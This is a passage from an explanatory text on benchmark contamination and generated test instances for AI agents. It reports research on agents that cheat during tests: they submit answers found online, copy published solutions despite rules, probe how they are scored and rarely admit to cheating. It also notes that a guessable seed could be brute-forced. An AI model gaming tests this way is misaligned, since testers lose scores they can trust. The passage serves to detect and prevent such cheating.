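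Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the training method's limit on each update. The method stops raising a word's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value. For a word with a probability of 85%, the limit would be 102%, so it never takes effect, while a word at 50% is stopped at 60%. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen words that were already very likely, such as those that make up a memorized answer.

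However, the two benchmarks differ in more than the leak. MATH-500 contains varied word problems, while RandomCalculation contains only arithmetic. MATH-500 answers are also scored as right or wrong, whereas a RandomCalculation answer can earn partial reward. If the correct value is 8,586, an answer that is 100 too high still earns about 0.49 out of 1. New problems in the style of MATH-500, scored the same way, would have isolated the effect of the leak better.

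### Students who hear about an exam

Large university courses sometimes let students choose an exam time within a period of several days, so students who take the exam early can tell later ones what was on it. Chen, West and Zilles (2018), in *How Much Randomization is Needed to Deter Collaborative Cheating on Asynchronous Exams?*, studied 13 such exams in an engineering course with 425 students. Each student received questions with individually randomized numbers. Some of the exams' question templates also appeared in the homework system, where students could practice on as many instances as they liked.

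The researchers could not observe students sharing information, so they looked for its effects on how students practiced. They checked whether students who had yet to take an exam concentrated on the homework templates that were on it once the first student had taken it. They flagged a student if that level of concentration had less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring by luck. On average, this identified 5.5% of the students on each exam.

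Some exam questions used the same template for everyone, while others drew a template at random from a pool of two or four. Flagged students scored about 2 points lower than others on questions nobody could practice, so the researchers measured the flagged students' advantage relative to that gap.

| Templates in the pool | Extra share of templates practiced | Score advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 points | 13 points |
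| 2 | 22 points | about 3 points |
| 4 | 17 points | about 2 points |

Random numbers alone did not remove the advantage. A student who knew that a particular template was coming could learn the method and apply it to any numbers. Pools of templates worked much better, partly because flagged students had practiced fewer of the templates in them. If their advantage had shrunk only in proportion to this practice, it would have been about 6.7 points with a pool of two and 5.1 with four. The actual advantage was smaller, and Chen and colleagues suggest that students also had trouble remembering more methods.

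The exact figures are uncertain because each of the larger pool sizes had only eight questions and the templates were not equally hard. Students who weren't flagged averaged 89% on the pools of two, which left little room for flagged students to do better. The general trend held under both stricter and looser rules for flagging students.

Class averages could easily have hidden this leak, because a 13-point advantage for 5.5% of students raises the average by only 0.7 points. *Do performance trends suggest wide-spread collaborative cheating on asynchronous exams?* (Chen, West and Zilles, 2017) examined a larger dataset of 29,492 exams and found that scores fell over the exam period, even after allowing for student ability. Silva, West and Zilles (2020) found that scores were only 3% higher with flexible exam times than with a single time for everyone. Randomizing the questions reduced that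 difference.

### Seeing one variant before another

Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, controlled exactly which questions people saw. They gave 406 undergraduates one of six practice tests, chosen at random, followed by the same final test of 27 GRE mathematics questions. For any question on the final test, a student had previously seen one of three things:

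- a *close variant*, with the same mathematics but different names and numbers
- an *appearance variant*, which looked similar but needed different mathematics
- a *matched question*, which was equally hard and on the same area of mathematics but otherwise unrelated

The table gives the average number of correct answers on each set of nine final questions, adjusted for ability.

| Seen before | Set A | Set B | Set C |
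|---|---|---|---|
| Close variant | 6.73 | 6.19 | 5.65 |
| Matched question | 6.92 | 5.72 | 5.23 |
| Appearance variant | 6.32 | 5.04 | 4.83 |

Compared with a matched question, a close variant raised scores by about 5 percentage points in sets B and C but made no significant difference in set A. An appearance variant lowered scores by 4 to 8 points. Averaged over the three sets, appearance variants lowered scores by more than twice as much as close variants raised them. Some students read worked solutions to the questions they had missed, but this had no significant effect.

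Morley's students benefited much less from a close variant than the engineering students, who gained 13 points. Morley's students saw each variant once, shortly before the final test. The engineering students could practice a template for days and knew, or had good reason to suspect, that it would be on the exam.

Morley and colleagues suggest that testers write templates in pairs, each producing lookalikes of the other's questions. In the calendar test, a lookalike of Priya's double booking could keep the same names and times but require moving the budget review instead. An agent that had memorized "move the supplier call" would then fail. But a low score on lookalikes isn't proof of memorization, because the students whose scores fell had only seen a similar question and had not cheated.

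### What carries over to AI

One result should carry over directly: new numbers don't protect a test against a known method, whether a person or a model knows it.

The benefit of a pool of four templates is less likely to carry over to models, because it depends on test-takers knowing only part of the pool. Suppose that knowing a template is worth 13 points, as in the engineering course. A student who has heard about one of the four templates gains about 3 points on average, because that template comes up a quarter of the time. A model that has trained on all four gains the full 13. If 20 templates have leaked, the pool would need about 87 templates to reduce the average advantage to 3 points. Students also have limited time and forget things, whereas a developer can train a model on thousands of templates.

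When a question enters a model's training data, every copy of that model has been trained on it. This leaves no unexposed copies for comparison, unlike an exam leak that reaches only one student in a class. The tester therefore needs either a version of the model trained without the question or a second set of questions that is just as hard and has never leaked.

### Public and private seeds

PARAMETR-Bench, the science test whose generator also fills in the grading criteria, uses the second approach. Its author published four seeds along with the images, tables and true values they produce, hoping that web crawlers would collect them for training. Another four seeds remain private. The same generator made both sets, so they are equally hard on average, and a future model that does better on the public seeds may have learned from the published data.

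The only results so far are a baseline from May 2026 of four models on both sets. The author planned to return to the experiment after about a year, once developers had trained new models.

The experiment is probably too small to detect a modest leak. Each set contains 16 instances, four from each of four tasks. The number needed depends on how much an agent's score varies between instances of the same task. If this standard deviation is σ and the smallest gap worth detecting is δ, the number of instances in each set is

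*n* = 7.85 × 2σ² / δ².

This is the earlier formula for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, with 2σ² in place of *V* because both sets contribute error. The tasks are the same in both sets, so differences between tasks cancel out.

| Standard deviation within a task | Instances per set to detect 5 points | Smallest gap detectable with 16 per set |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 141 | 15 points |
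| 25 points | 393 | 25 points |
| 49 points (pass or fail, 60% passing) | 1,507 | 49 points |

With a standard deviation of 25 points, a tester would need about 98 seeds per task instead of four. For a single task with four public and four private seeds, the gap would have to be about 50 points.

The grader checks about 1,900 criteria in each set, but these are not independent. An agent that misreads an image early in a task will often fail many later criteria as a result. The smallest gap the experiment can detect is therefore larger than the 4.5 points or so that a calculation assuming independence would give.

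Even if the author later added an unlimited number of private seeds, the smallest detectable gap would still be about 18 points with 16 public instances and a standard deviation of 25. To detect a smaller gap, the author would need to publish more instances before developers collect the training data for the models to be tested. If all four current models score higher on the public set in the baseline, the author can also subtract that difference from the gap in later models.

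The absence of a gap could mean that the test resists contamination even when its data is public, as the author would conclude, but it could also mean that developers filtered out the data, that the model saw it too few times to remember it, or that the gap is too small to detect. To help distinguish these explanations, the author could plant a leak by training an open model on the published instances and their solutions, then testing it on both sets. If even this model showed no gap, the data would be hard to exploit. If it showed a large gap, the absence of one in a commercial model would more likely mean that the commercial model had not learned the data.

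### How far the next instance must vary

The necessary amount of variation depends on what the agent learned from the earlier instance. Suppose that an agent has seen Priya's double booking and its solution. Changing more of the calendar makes progressively more of that knowledge useless:

| Change | What may still work |
|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | The complete solution |
| New names, same times | The same move, with different names |
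| New events and times | A method for finding overlaps in one person's calendar |
| A room clash instead of a personal one | General experience with the calendar tools |
| A different kind of office task | General skills such as reading records and checking work |

New events and times stop an agent from replaying an old solution, provided they also change the solution. They don't stop it from reusing a method, and the engineering exams suggest that knowing a method can help a lot. Only templates that require different methods reduce that advantage. A tester needs such templates only if the score is meant to measure scheduling in general, not just personal double bookings.

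An experiment could find the distance at which a particular model loses the advantage. The tester would train one copy on a set of calendars with solutions and another on the same amount of unrelated office work, then give both copies new calendars at each distance in the table. Both copies would have had the same amount of training, so any difference between them would come from what they trained on. Sun and colleagues could not establish this with untrained comparison models. Assigning calendars to copies at random, as Morley and colleagues did with students, would also keep the tester from mistaking an easy set for a benefit of the leak.

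## Answers found during the test

An agent that has never trained on a test can still find the answers while taking it, on the web or in files on the machine it is using. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls both *solution contamination*. In one of its tests, agents had to fix old bugs in public software, and some downloaded a later version that already contained the fix. In another, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file.

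Contamination in training depends only on a model's training data and the test, so it stays the same however often the model takes the test. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that finding answers during a test depends on the particular run. The same agent may find an answer with its search tool on but not with it off. A test's author therefore can't guarantee that no agent will find the answers, so whoever runs the test has to record what the agent could reach and check what it did. Of the 38 published evaluations that Angulo and colleagues examined, 21 gave the system some way to find answers, and only one of those fully described the precautions against it.

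### Copies of the test on the web

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI published the first study of the problem, *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). They ran three Perplexity search agents on three public tests and counted a question as affected if the agent retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. This happened for about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. The share was about 1% for SimpleQA and 2% to 4% for GPQA.

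Accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15% when the team blocked Hugging Face. If this means 15 percentage points, the copies raised the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. The full effect may be larger, because the check recognized copies on only one site. Many of the copies came from other users, some of whom had removed the *canary string*, a marker that helps developers keep test questions out of training data. One agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

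### Three levels of leak

A copy of the test in the search results doesn't necessarily give the agent an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels of leak and detect each in a different way:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include an address that points to the test, for example because it contains the test's name. A program compares the addresses with a list of patterns.
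- *Question-context leakage*: a page contains the question's wording or the passage it came from, but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the question's.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model reads the page and decides. On one test that people also checked, it found 83% of these leaks and raised no false alarms.

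They applied these checks to Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose searches are all visible, on six sets of medical questions.

| Test | Questions | Answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
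| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

The estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4% comes from 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them, but 20.8% on the 77 for which no search result pointed to a test. Those 77 questions may have been harder, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The agent found an explicit answer to only three questions, so the leaked answers raised its score by at most two points.

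On MedMCQA, the agent found the answers to almost a quarter of the questions and got about 95% of those right. When the search results pointed to the test but the agent opened no page with the question or answer, it got 84% right. If it would also have got 84% of the leaked questions right without the leak, finding the answers added about 2.5 points to its overall score of 87.3%. The agent did better on questions without suspicious search results (90.2%) than overall, so comparing only those two scores suggests that leaks lowered the score.

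Leaks can also be common but make little difference to scores when a model can already answer most of the questions. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

### Searching to confirm a guess

An agent that already knows the answer can use search just to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines this using BrowseComp, a public set of questions meant to require long searches. With no search tool, one model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents could search, more than half of their queries followed up ideas from their own reasoning instead of leads from pages they had found.

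In another experiment, agents searched a fixed library of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answers. The agents solved an average of 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool. The researchers conclude that agents depend on their existing knowledge and use search mainly to check it. But an agent that gives up a correct guess because it can't find support may just be cautious, which is often desirable outside a test.

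The researchers then had people write 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, the eleven models scored 28% to 43%, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 14 to 36. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions don't seem harder in general. The models' existing knowledge probably explains much of the drop, but BrowseComp has also been public for longer, so some models may have trained on its questions or found the answers online.

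### What a fresh instance removes and what it leaves

Angulo and colleagues list newly generated instances among the remedies that don't stop agents from acquiring answers during a run. Agents can still find answers stored in the test environment, but no web page can contain the answer to a question about a calendar generated when the test starts.

The agent may still find a programming guide that explains how to detect overlapping events. If the generator's code is public, the agent can also read about patterns that it would otherwise have to learn through practice. The tester has to keep the grading files and the seed out of the agent's reach, because the agent could use the seed to rebuild the calendar and its answer.

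A secret seed must also be hard to guess. Suppose a public generator takes a millisecond to produce a calendar. An agent could try seeds 1 to 10,000 in ten seconds and see which one produces the calendar in its test. Trying all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would take about 50 days on one processor, but little more than an hour on a thousand. A random 128-bit seed makes such a search impossible in practice, if the generator uses all 128 bits. Testers can also publish a cryptographic hash of the seed when the test starts, so that they can show later that they didn't switch seeds after seeing the results. The hash is a short fingerprint that identifies the seed without revealing it.

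The grader should run on a separate machine after the agent has finished, using a copy of the final calendar. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a security evaluation had tried to find out how it was scored.

### Looking up a method

People look things up at work, so a test that forbids all searching may underestimate what an agent can do in practice. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested agents on problems from old security competitions. They treated searching for relevant techniques as part of the task, since human contestants normally start that way, and counted only the use of published solutions as cheating. Giving an agent web search raised its successes from 68 to 130 out of 540 (12.6% to 24.1%), a gain of 62. The agent copied an answer in 63 cases and used a published solution in another eight,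 so cheating could account for the whole gain, and looking up techniques may have helped very little.

Whether looking up a method is legitimate depends on what the test is meant to measure. If a company wants to know whether an agent can keep its calendars in order, the agent can legitimately use a programming guide, just as an employee could. But if a researcher wants to know whether a model can work out a scheduling method by itself, the same guide gives away the answer. A useful criterion, from CAISI's definition of solution contamination, is whether the information would be available in the real situation that the test imitates. A guide to calendar software meets this criterion, but an article about the patterns in this particular generator fails it, even though the article explains a method and contains no answers.

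The rules should specify what the agent may and may not look up. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes a rule that was too broad because it forbade looking up any details of a software flaw. The revised rule lets agents download and inspect the software, as human researchers would, but not read analyses of the flaw. A rule for the calendar test could read: "You may consult software documentation and general advice on scheduling. You may not look for this test, its generator, its seeds or its grading files."

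Agents don't always follow rules against looking for answers. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 security problems with published solutions. Without a rule, the models tried to find a solution or answer, instead of working it out, on 33.0% of the problems. An ordinary rule reduced the share to 18.6%, and a stricter one that threatened automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%.

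With no rule in place, the models passed 41.5% of the problems, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating. But under the strictest rule, the models passed 36.6%, including 34.4% without any sign of cheating. This suggests that they could have honestly solved many of the problems they cheated on, and that cheating raised the original score by only 5 to 7 points.

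A search can count as cheating even if no rule forbade it. CAISI's *Background* argues that a measurement's validity depends only on what the tester intended, not on whether the model knew it was doing something wrong. A score that includes copied answers is misleading either way. If nobody enforces the rules, comparisons also favor the agents that ignore them. Testers therefore need to read the records of each run, usually with help from another model, and count a violation as a failure. Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough, since *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models described their own attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time.

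Comparing an agent's scores with and without search shows how much looking things up helps. On a public test, the difference may include copied answers, but on fresh instances from an unpublished generator, it can only come from methods and general knowledge the agent finds.

### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Answers it blocks | Cost | Loss of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | Those on sites the tester knows about | Low, but the list needs updating | Small |
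| Offline copy of the web | Those the tester finds and removes | High | Moderate, because pages become outdated and never fail to load |
| Fictional content | Those the agent remembers or could find online | Low with a generator | Moderate, because names are unfamiliar and the real web has nothing about them |
| Seed drawn at the start | Any on the web | Very low | None beyond that of the generator |

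Blocking sites is easy but incomplete. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, total scores fell only slightly. Allowing only pages from before a test's release also lowered scores on two of the three tests, so later pages on other sites may have helped too. Allowing only approved sources can also fail. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the 100 MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles, Wang and colleagues found leaks for 78% of the questions.

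Cutting off the internet completely is safer, but how much is lost depends on the task. CAISI found that agents used the internet mostly to install software. It now runs its programming tests offline, while its security tests allow software installation and a few approved sites. The calendar test would lose little without the web.

A test of web research can use an offline library, so that every agent searches the same pages and the tester can remove those with answers, but someone has to collect the pages and keep them current. Alternatively, a generator can produce a fictional company and all its documents. The unfamiliar names may make the task harder, as they seemed to in MemoReason's fictitious articles.

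Drawing the seed when the test starts takes almost no effort, but it works only for tasks that a program can generate. It is also less secure if several agents take the same version of the test at different times. An agent with web access may put parts of a question into its search queries, and Han and colleagues warn that published search logs can spread test questions further. To reduce this risk, the tester can run all the agents at the same time or keep the records private until the last one has finished.

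## Agents that have trained on the same generator

Drawing the seed when the test starts keeps the answers off the web, but the developer may already have trained the agent on a million other instances from the same generator. Reinforcement learning researchers studied this situation first. They train agents on generated game levels, so they know which levels each agent has played and can measure how well it plays new ones.

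### Training levels and test levels

For years, researchers commonly tested game-playing agents on the same levels that the agents had trained on. With a generator, they can use one set of seeds for training levels and another for test levels. The *generalization gap* is the agent's average score on its training levels minus its average score on new levels from the same generator. In the notation of contextual Markov decision processes, an agent with strategy π that trained on levels *c*₁ to *c*ₙ has the gap

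gap = (1/*n*) Σ R(π, *M*_{*c*ᵢ}) − E_{*c* ~ *p*(*c*)} [R(π, *M_c*)].

A large gap between an agent's performance on its training levels and on new ones means that it has *overfitted*, learning peculiarities of the training levels that don't help elsewhere. An agent with no gap may still play both sets of levels badly.

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) found that agents could memorize many generated mazes. Two common safeguards, randomly repeating the agent's last action and varying its starting position, often failed to prevent this.

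In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on simplified versions of four old arcade games. In one, based on *The Legend of Zelda*, the player must take a key to a door without being killed. After training on a single handmade level, an agent scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on that level. On four of the six other sets of levels, it scored lower than a program that pressed buttons at random.

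The team then generated a new training level for every attempt. The agents learned to play new generated levels in all four games, but they did not always do well on levels designed by people. For each game, the table shows the score from the better of two training methods, as a share of the highest possible score.

| Game | New generated levels, hardest setting | Five handmade levels |
|---|---|---|
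| Solarfox | 63% | 45–76% |
| Zelda | 66% | 11–47% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 10–20% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

The good result on Solarfox comes from a single training run. The failure on Frogs is clearer, because the agents won more than half of the generated levels and none of the handmade ones. Repeated levels can't explain this failure, since the generators could produce between about 10^8 and 10^24 levels, depending on the difficulty. Justesen and colleagues describe this as overfitting "on a higher level", to the generator's whole range of levels instead of to particular levels.

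### How many levels CoinRun agents needed

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how the gap depends on the number of training levels in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In their game, CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right, so an agent could learn simply to run right. The team trained each agent for 256 million steps, on between 100 and 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, then tested it on new levels without further training. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by agents with a small neural network and by agents with a deeper one.

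| Training levels | Small: training | Small: new | Deeper: training | Deeper: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points. With 4,000 levels, the deeper network's gap fell below 2 points, while the small network's was still almost 12. The number of levels needed therefore depends on the agent as well as the generator, and it also depends on the game. On generated mazes, the deeper network with an added memory component still had a gap of almost 12 points after training on 16,000 levels, and needed 64,000 to bring it below one point.

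An agent that does as well on new levels as on its training levels may still have more to learn. In a harder version of CoinRun, agents that trained on 25,600 levels scored 12.2 on both training levels and new ones. Agents with an unlimited supply scored 15.9 on new levels after the same amount of training.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Cobbe and colleagues found that randomness could help. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones during training improved its score on new CoinRun levels more than the standard techniques against overfitting did. They expected the benefit to vary between games.

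### Sixteen games and a fixed sequence of levels

Procgen extended these experiments to 16 games, including CoinRun. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes training agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted strongly to the small sets in almost every game. It took as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones.

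In many of the games, scores on the training levels rose once the training set passed a certain size, which is surprising because a larger set is harder to memorize. The designers say this is because levels vary widely in difficulty, so the set works as a curriculum in which easy levels teach skills that help with hard ones. Variation in difficulty can therefore be useful in training, although it makes test scores less precise. The designers also warn that in some games the gap between training and test scores was small only because the agents played both sets of levels badly.

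Another experiment used a fixed sequence of levels. Every attempt started at the first level, and the agent moved to the next only after completing the current one. In most games, agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the designers tested them with the levels in random order, they found that the agents had "learned almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". Without that test, the rising training scores would have looked like progress at the game.

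### Why more levels shrink the gap

An agent can solve its training levels by memorizing a route through each one, or by learning rules that work on many levels, such as jumping when a pit is close. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels saw about 2 million of them. If the other agents made a similar number of attempts, those with 100 levels played each one about 20,000 times, and those with 16,000 levels played each one about 125 times. Memorizing a route for every level becomes harder when there are more levels and the agent practices each one less, while a general rule improves with practice on any level. With more training levels, a new level is also more likely to resemble one of them.

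*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found the same trend in simulated control tasks, where agents generalized better when they trained on more seeds. It also used random rewards to measure memorization. Random rewards follow no general rule, so an agent that collects them reliably must have memorized where they are.

Statistical theory gives a guarantee about the gap. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training selects one of *H* possible strategies. With *n* random training levels, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

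gap ≤ √[(ln *H* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

If someone had chosen the strategy in advance, its average score on *n* random levels would be close to its true average. But training favors strategies that do well on those particular levels. The term ln *H* allows for the greater chance that some strategy does well by luck when there are more to choose from.

The guarantee requires far more levels than neural networks need in practice. A network with 600,000 weights of 32 bits each can represent up to 2^19,200,000 strategies, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 points would take about 665 million levels. CoinRun's deeper network had a gap of 7 points after training on only 2,000. The calculation assumes that training might pick any strategy that fits the levels, and doesn't account for its tendency to find rules that work on many of them. Researchers have tried to use the structure of the problem in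 more specialized theories. *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, develops a theory of learning from a finite set of levels and uses it to design a training method that discourages strategies specific to one level.

The guarantee also assumes that the new levels come from the same generator, so it doesn't cover handmade levels like those in Frogs, however many generated levels the agent has seen.

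### Four hidden games

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The organizers added four games that the participants had never seen (Caterpillar, Gemjourney, Hovercraft and Safezone) to the 16 in Procgen. Teams submitted training code, not trained agents. The organizers ran the code separately on each game for 8 million steps, then tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels.

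Every finalist entered two tracks, one with unlimited training levels and one with only 200 per game. On a scale where 1 is roughly the highest possible score, the winning team scored 0.77 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200. The organizers' baseline scored 0.37 and 0.20. The entry that ranked second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200, so learning quickly from unlimited levels did not ensure good generalization from a few.

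The hidden games prevented teams from tailoring their code to every game in the competition. But the agents trained on the hidden games before the organizers evaluated the agents, so the competition measured how well the code could learn a new game, not whether an already trained agent could play one. The final scores also average all 20 games, 16 of which were public, so they don't show how the entries did on the hidden games alone.

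A tester who receives a finished language-model agent usually doesn't train it on the test's generator, but the agent's developer may already have done so without telling anyone.

### Generators as training data for language models

Public generators attract developers because they provide unlimited problems with automatic grading. The library from Stojanovski and colleagues covers algebra, geometry, logic, graph theory and common games, and lets the developer adjust the difficulty. Li and colleagues explain in their survey of agent environments that a fixed set of training problems may be too hard for a model at first and too easy later, whereas a generator's difficulty can be raised as the model improves.

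Developers usually hope that training on a generator will improve a model's general ability as well as its scores on that generator. *RLVE* (2025) presents 400 environments for training language models, including one on sorting. An ordinary program sorts numbers faster and more reliably than a language model does, so the purpose is to teach the reasoning involved. Working through a simple search procedure by hand, for instance, might teach a model to break problems down, check its work and go back after a mistake.

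Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, took this approach with longer office and programming tasks. They used seeded generators to produce 1,170 training environments. Each generator first creates a complete and correct world, such as a shop's customers, products and sales. It then writes this world to files and damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating records. The agent has to repair the damage, and the grader compares its work with the original world.

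The team modeled the generators on seven kinds of work in Agents' Last Exam, a test it also used for evaluation, so it checked whether the training environments overlapped with the evaluation tasks. No environment shared a run of eight or more words with any evaluation task. The team also calculated the *Jaccard similarity* of the instructions, which is the amount of text two instructions share divided by the total amount of distinct text in both. For the typical task from Agents' Last Exam, the most similar training environment scored 0.22. Tasks within that test were more similar to one another, at 0.28.

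These checks make it unlikely that the agent saw the test's wording in training, but they can't detect tasks that share a method. For example, two calendar tasks may be solved the same way even if they have no phrase in common.

Other checks covered the variety of the environments. Each generator had to produce different worlds and files from at least six seeds, though different worlds can still pose the same problem. The team also required every valid pair of features, such as a kind of damage and a dataset size, to appear together at least once. One such pairing is enough to pass, so an agent could still learn that a certain kind of damage nearly always comes with large datasets.

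### Whether the practice transfers

Hu and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B on all their environments, then tested it on Agents' Last Exam and three versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. They had not based the generators on Terminal-Bench.

| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training | Extra tasks solved per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, computing and mathematics | 18 | 12% | 16% | 0.7 |
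| Terminal-Bench 3.0, selected tasks | 22 | 9% | 14% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, selected tasks | 18 | 4% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 76.4% | 79.4% | 2.7 |

The model improved no more on the test that the generators imitated than on the others, which suggests that it learned something about command-line work in general. However, three of the four gains amount to only about one task per run, too small to compare precisely. A smaller and a larger model also improved on the versions of Terminal-Bench they were tested on, so the evidence for transfer is somewhat stronger than any single row suggests.

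Training on a generator doesn't always help, even on related tasks. When Hu and colleagues trained the smaller model with rewards only for complete success, its average graded score on Agents' Last Exam stayed at 25%. When they added rewards for partial progress, the score rose to 29%. A tester who learns that a developer used a public generator therefore still doesn't know how much the agent gained from it.

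Hu and colleagues found gains on tests that differed from the training environments, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on near-copies of a benchmark mostly helped with that benchmark. The variety of the training data may explain the difference, since the environments covered seven kinds of work and the near-copies imitated one benchmark at a time. But the two studies also used different models and training methods, so comparing them can't establish that variety was the cause.

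### Chollet's objection to generated tests

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a fixed generator is a poor basis for a test of general intelligence. Someone had to write the generator, so it is presumably a fairly simple program. A developer or agent that works out how it operates could solve everything it produces. A fixed program also limits how varied and complex the tasks can be.

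Chollet describes a table that stores every situation from training together with the right action. In a new situation, the table uses the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited training data, such a table can master any video game, although it can barely handle unfamiliar situations. Its generalization gap would shrink as it stored more levels, just as the CoinRun agents' gap shrank with more training levels. A small gap alone therefore can't show whether an agent has learned rules or just trained on enough similar cases.

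Chollet calls success on new levels of a familiar game *local generalization*. *Broad generalization* means coping with a wide range of tasks, including situations that the system's creators could not have foreseen. To express how much a test demands, Chollet uses *H*(*s*), the length of the shortest program that produces *s*, and *H*(*s* | *t*), the length when the program can also use *t*. The *generalization difficulty* of a task is

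*H*(test solution | training solution) / *H*(test solution).

The training solution is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the practice material, and the test solution is the shortest that reaches the required score on the test. If an agent has practiced on three calendars, the shortest training solution might be a list of three changes, which is little help with a fourth calendar. With a thousand calendars, the shortest solution is probably a general method for finding and fixing clashes. That method already passes the test, so the generalization difficulty is close to zero. No program can calculate these lengths exactly in every case, but the formula shows why new seeds require less generalization as practice increases.

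Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists mostly of handmade puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the test-taker must infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. The original set had 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them private.

Other researchers have since written generators for the public ARC puzzles. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024) provides one for each of the 400 training puzzles. The generators vary features, such as grid size, that the original examples kept constant even though the rule did not require it. *ARC-GEN* (2025) is a later generator. Developers can turn any published puzzle into a template this way and get unlimited practice examples for its rule. The private puzzles remain new because their rules are different.

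### When mastering the generator is the goal

Procgen's designers view generated tests more favorably. To master one of their games, an agent needs a strategy that works however the generator varies the level, and they consider this harder and more relevant than learning a handful of fixed levels. If a generator varies everything that matters in a job, an agent that has mastered the generator has the skill the employer wants.

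Chollet agrees that more training data is a fair way to acquire a particular skill, but disagrees about what that skill is evidence of. A correct sorting program doesn't generalize at all in Chollet's sense, because its procedure already covers every possible list. That reliability is useful to a company that needs sorted lists, but the program's success is no evidence that it could do anything else.

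Knowing how a generator works is also less useful for some tasks than Chollet suggests. A few lines of code can generate a factoring problem by multiplying two large prime numbers, but reading that code doesn't make the factors easier to find. Knowing the generator helps more when each problem contains a planted fault of a known kind. An agent that knows the usual kinds of damage in Hu and colleagues' files can look for those first.

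Judging whether a generator is varied enough is hard. Li and colleagues report that researchers have established ways to check whether environments are correct, but have done less work on measuring their diversity. The number of instances a generator can produce is a poor guide to its variety, as the Frogs agents' failure on handmade levels shows.

Chollet proposes replacing the fixed generator with a "teacher" program that keeps inventing tasks to challenge each agent, drawing on an outside source such as the real world. This would make the test harder to learn in advance. But each agent would receive tasks chosen for its abilities, so the tester could no longer compare agents' raw scores. Chollet also proposes training an agent on one game, then measuring how much practice it needs to reach a set standard on related games that its developers have never seen.

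### New seeds, new templates and new generators

A tester who suspects that an agent has trained on the generator can change the seeds, the templates or the whole generator. The table uses calendars as an example to show what success on each kind of test would mean.

| Test | What changes | What a pass shows | What may still explain the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
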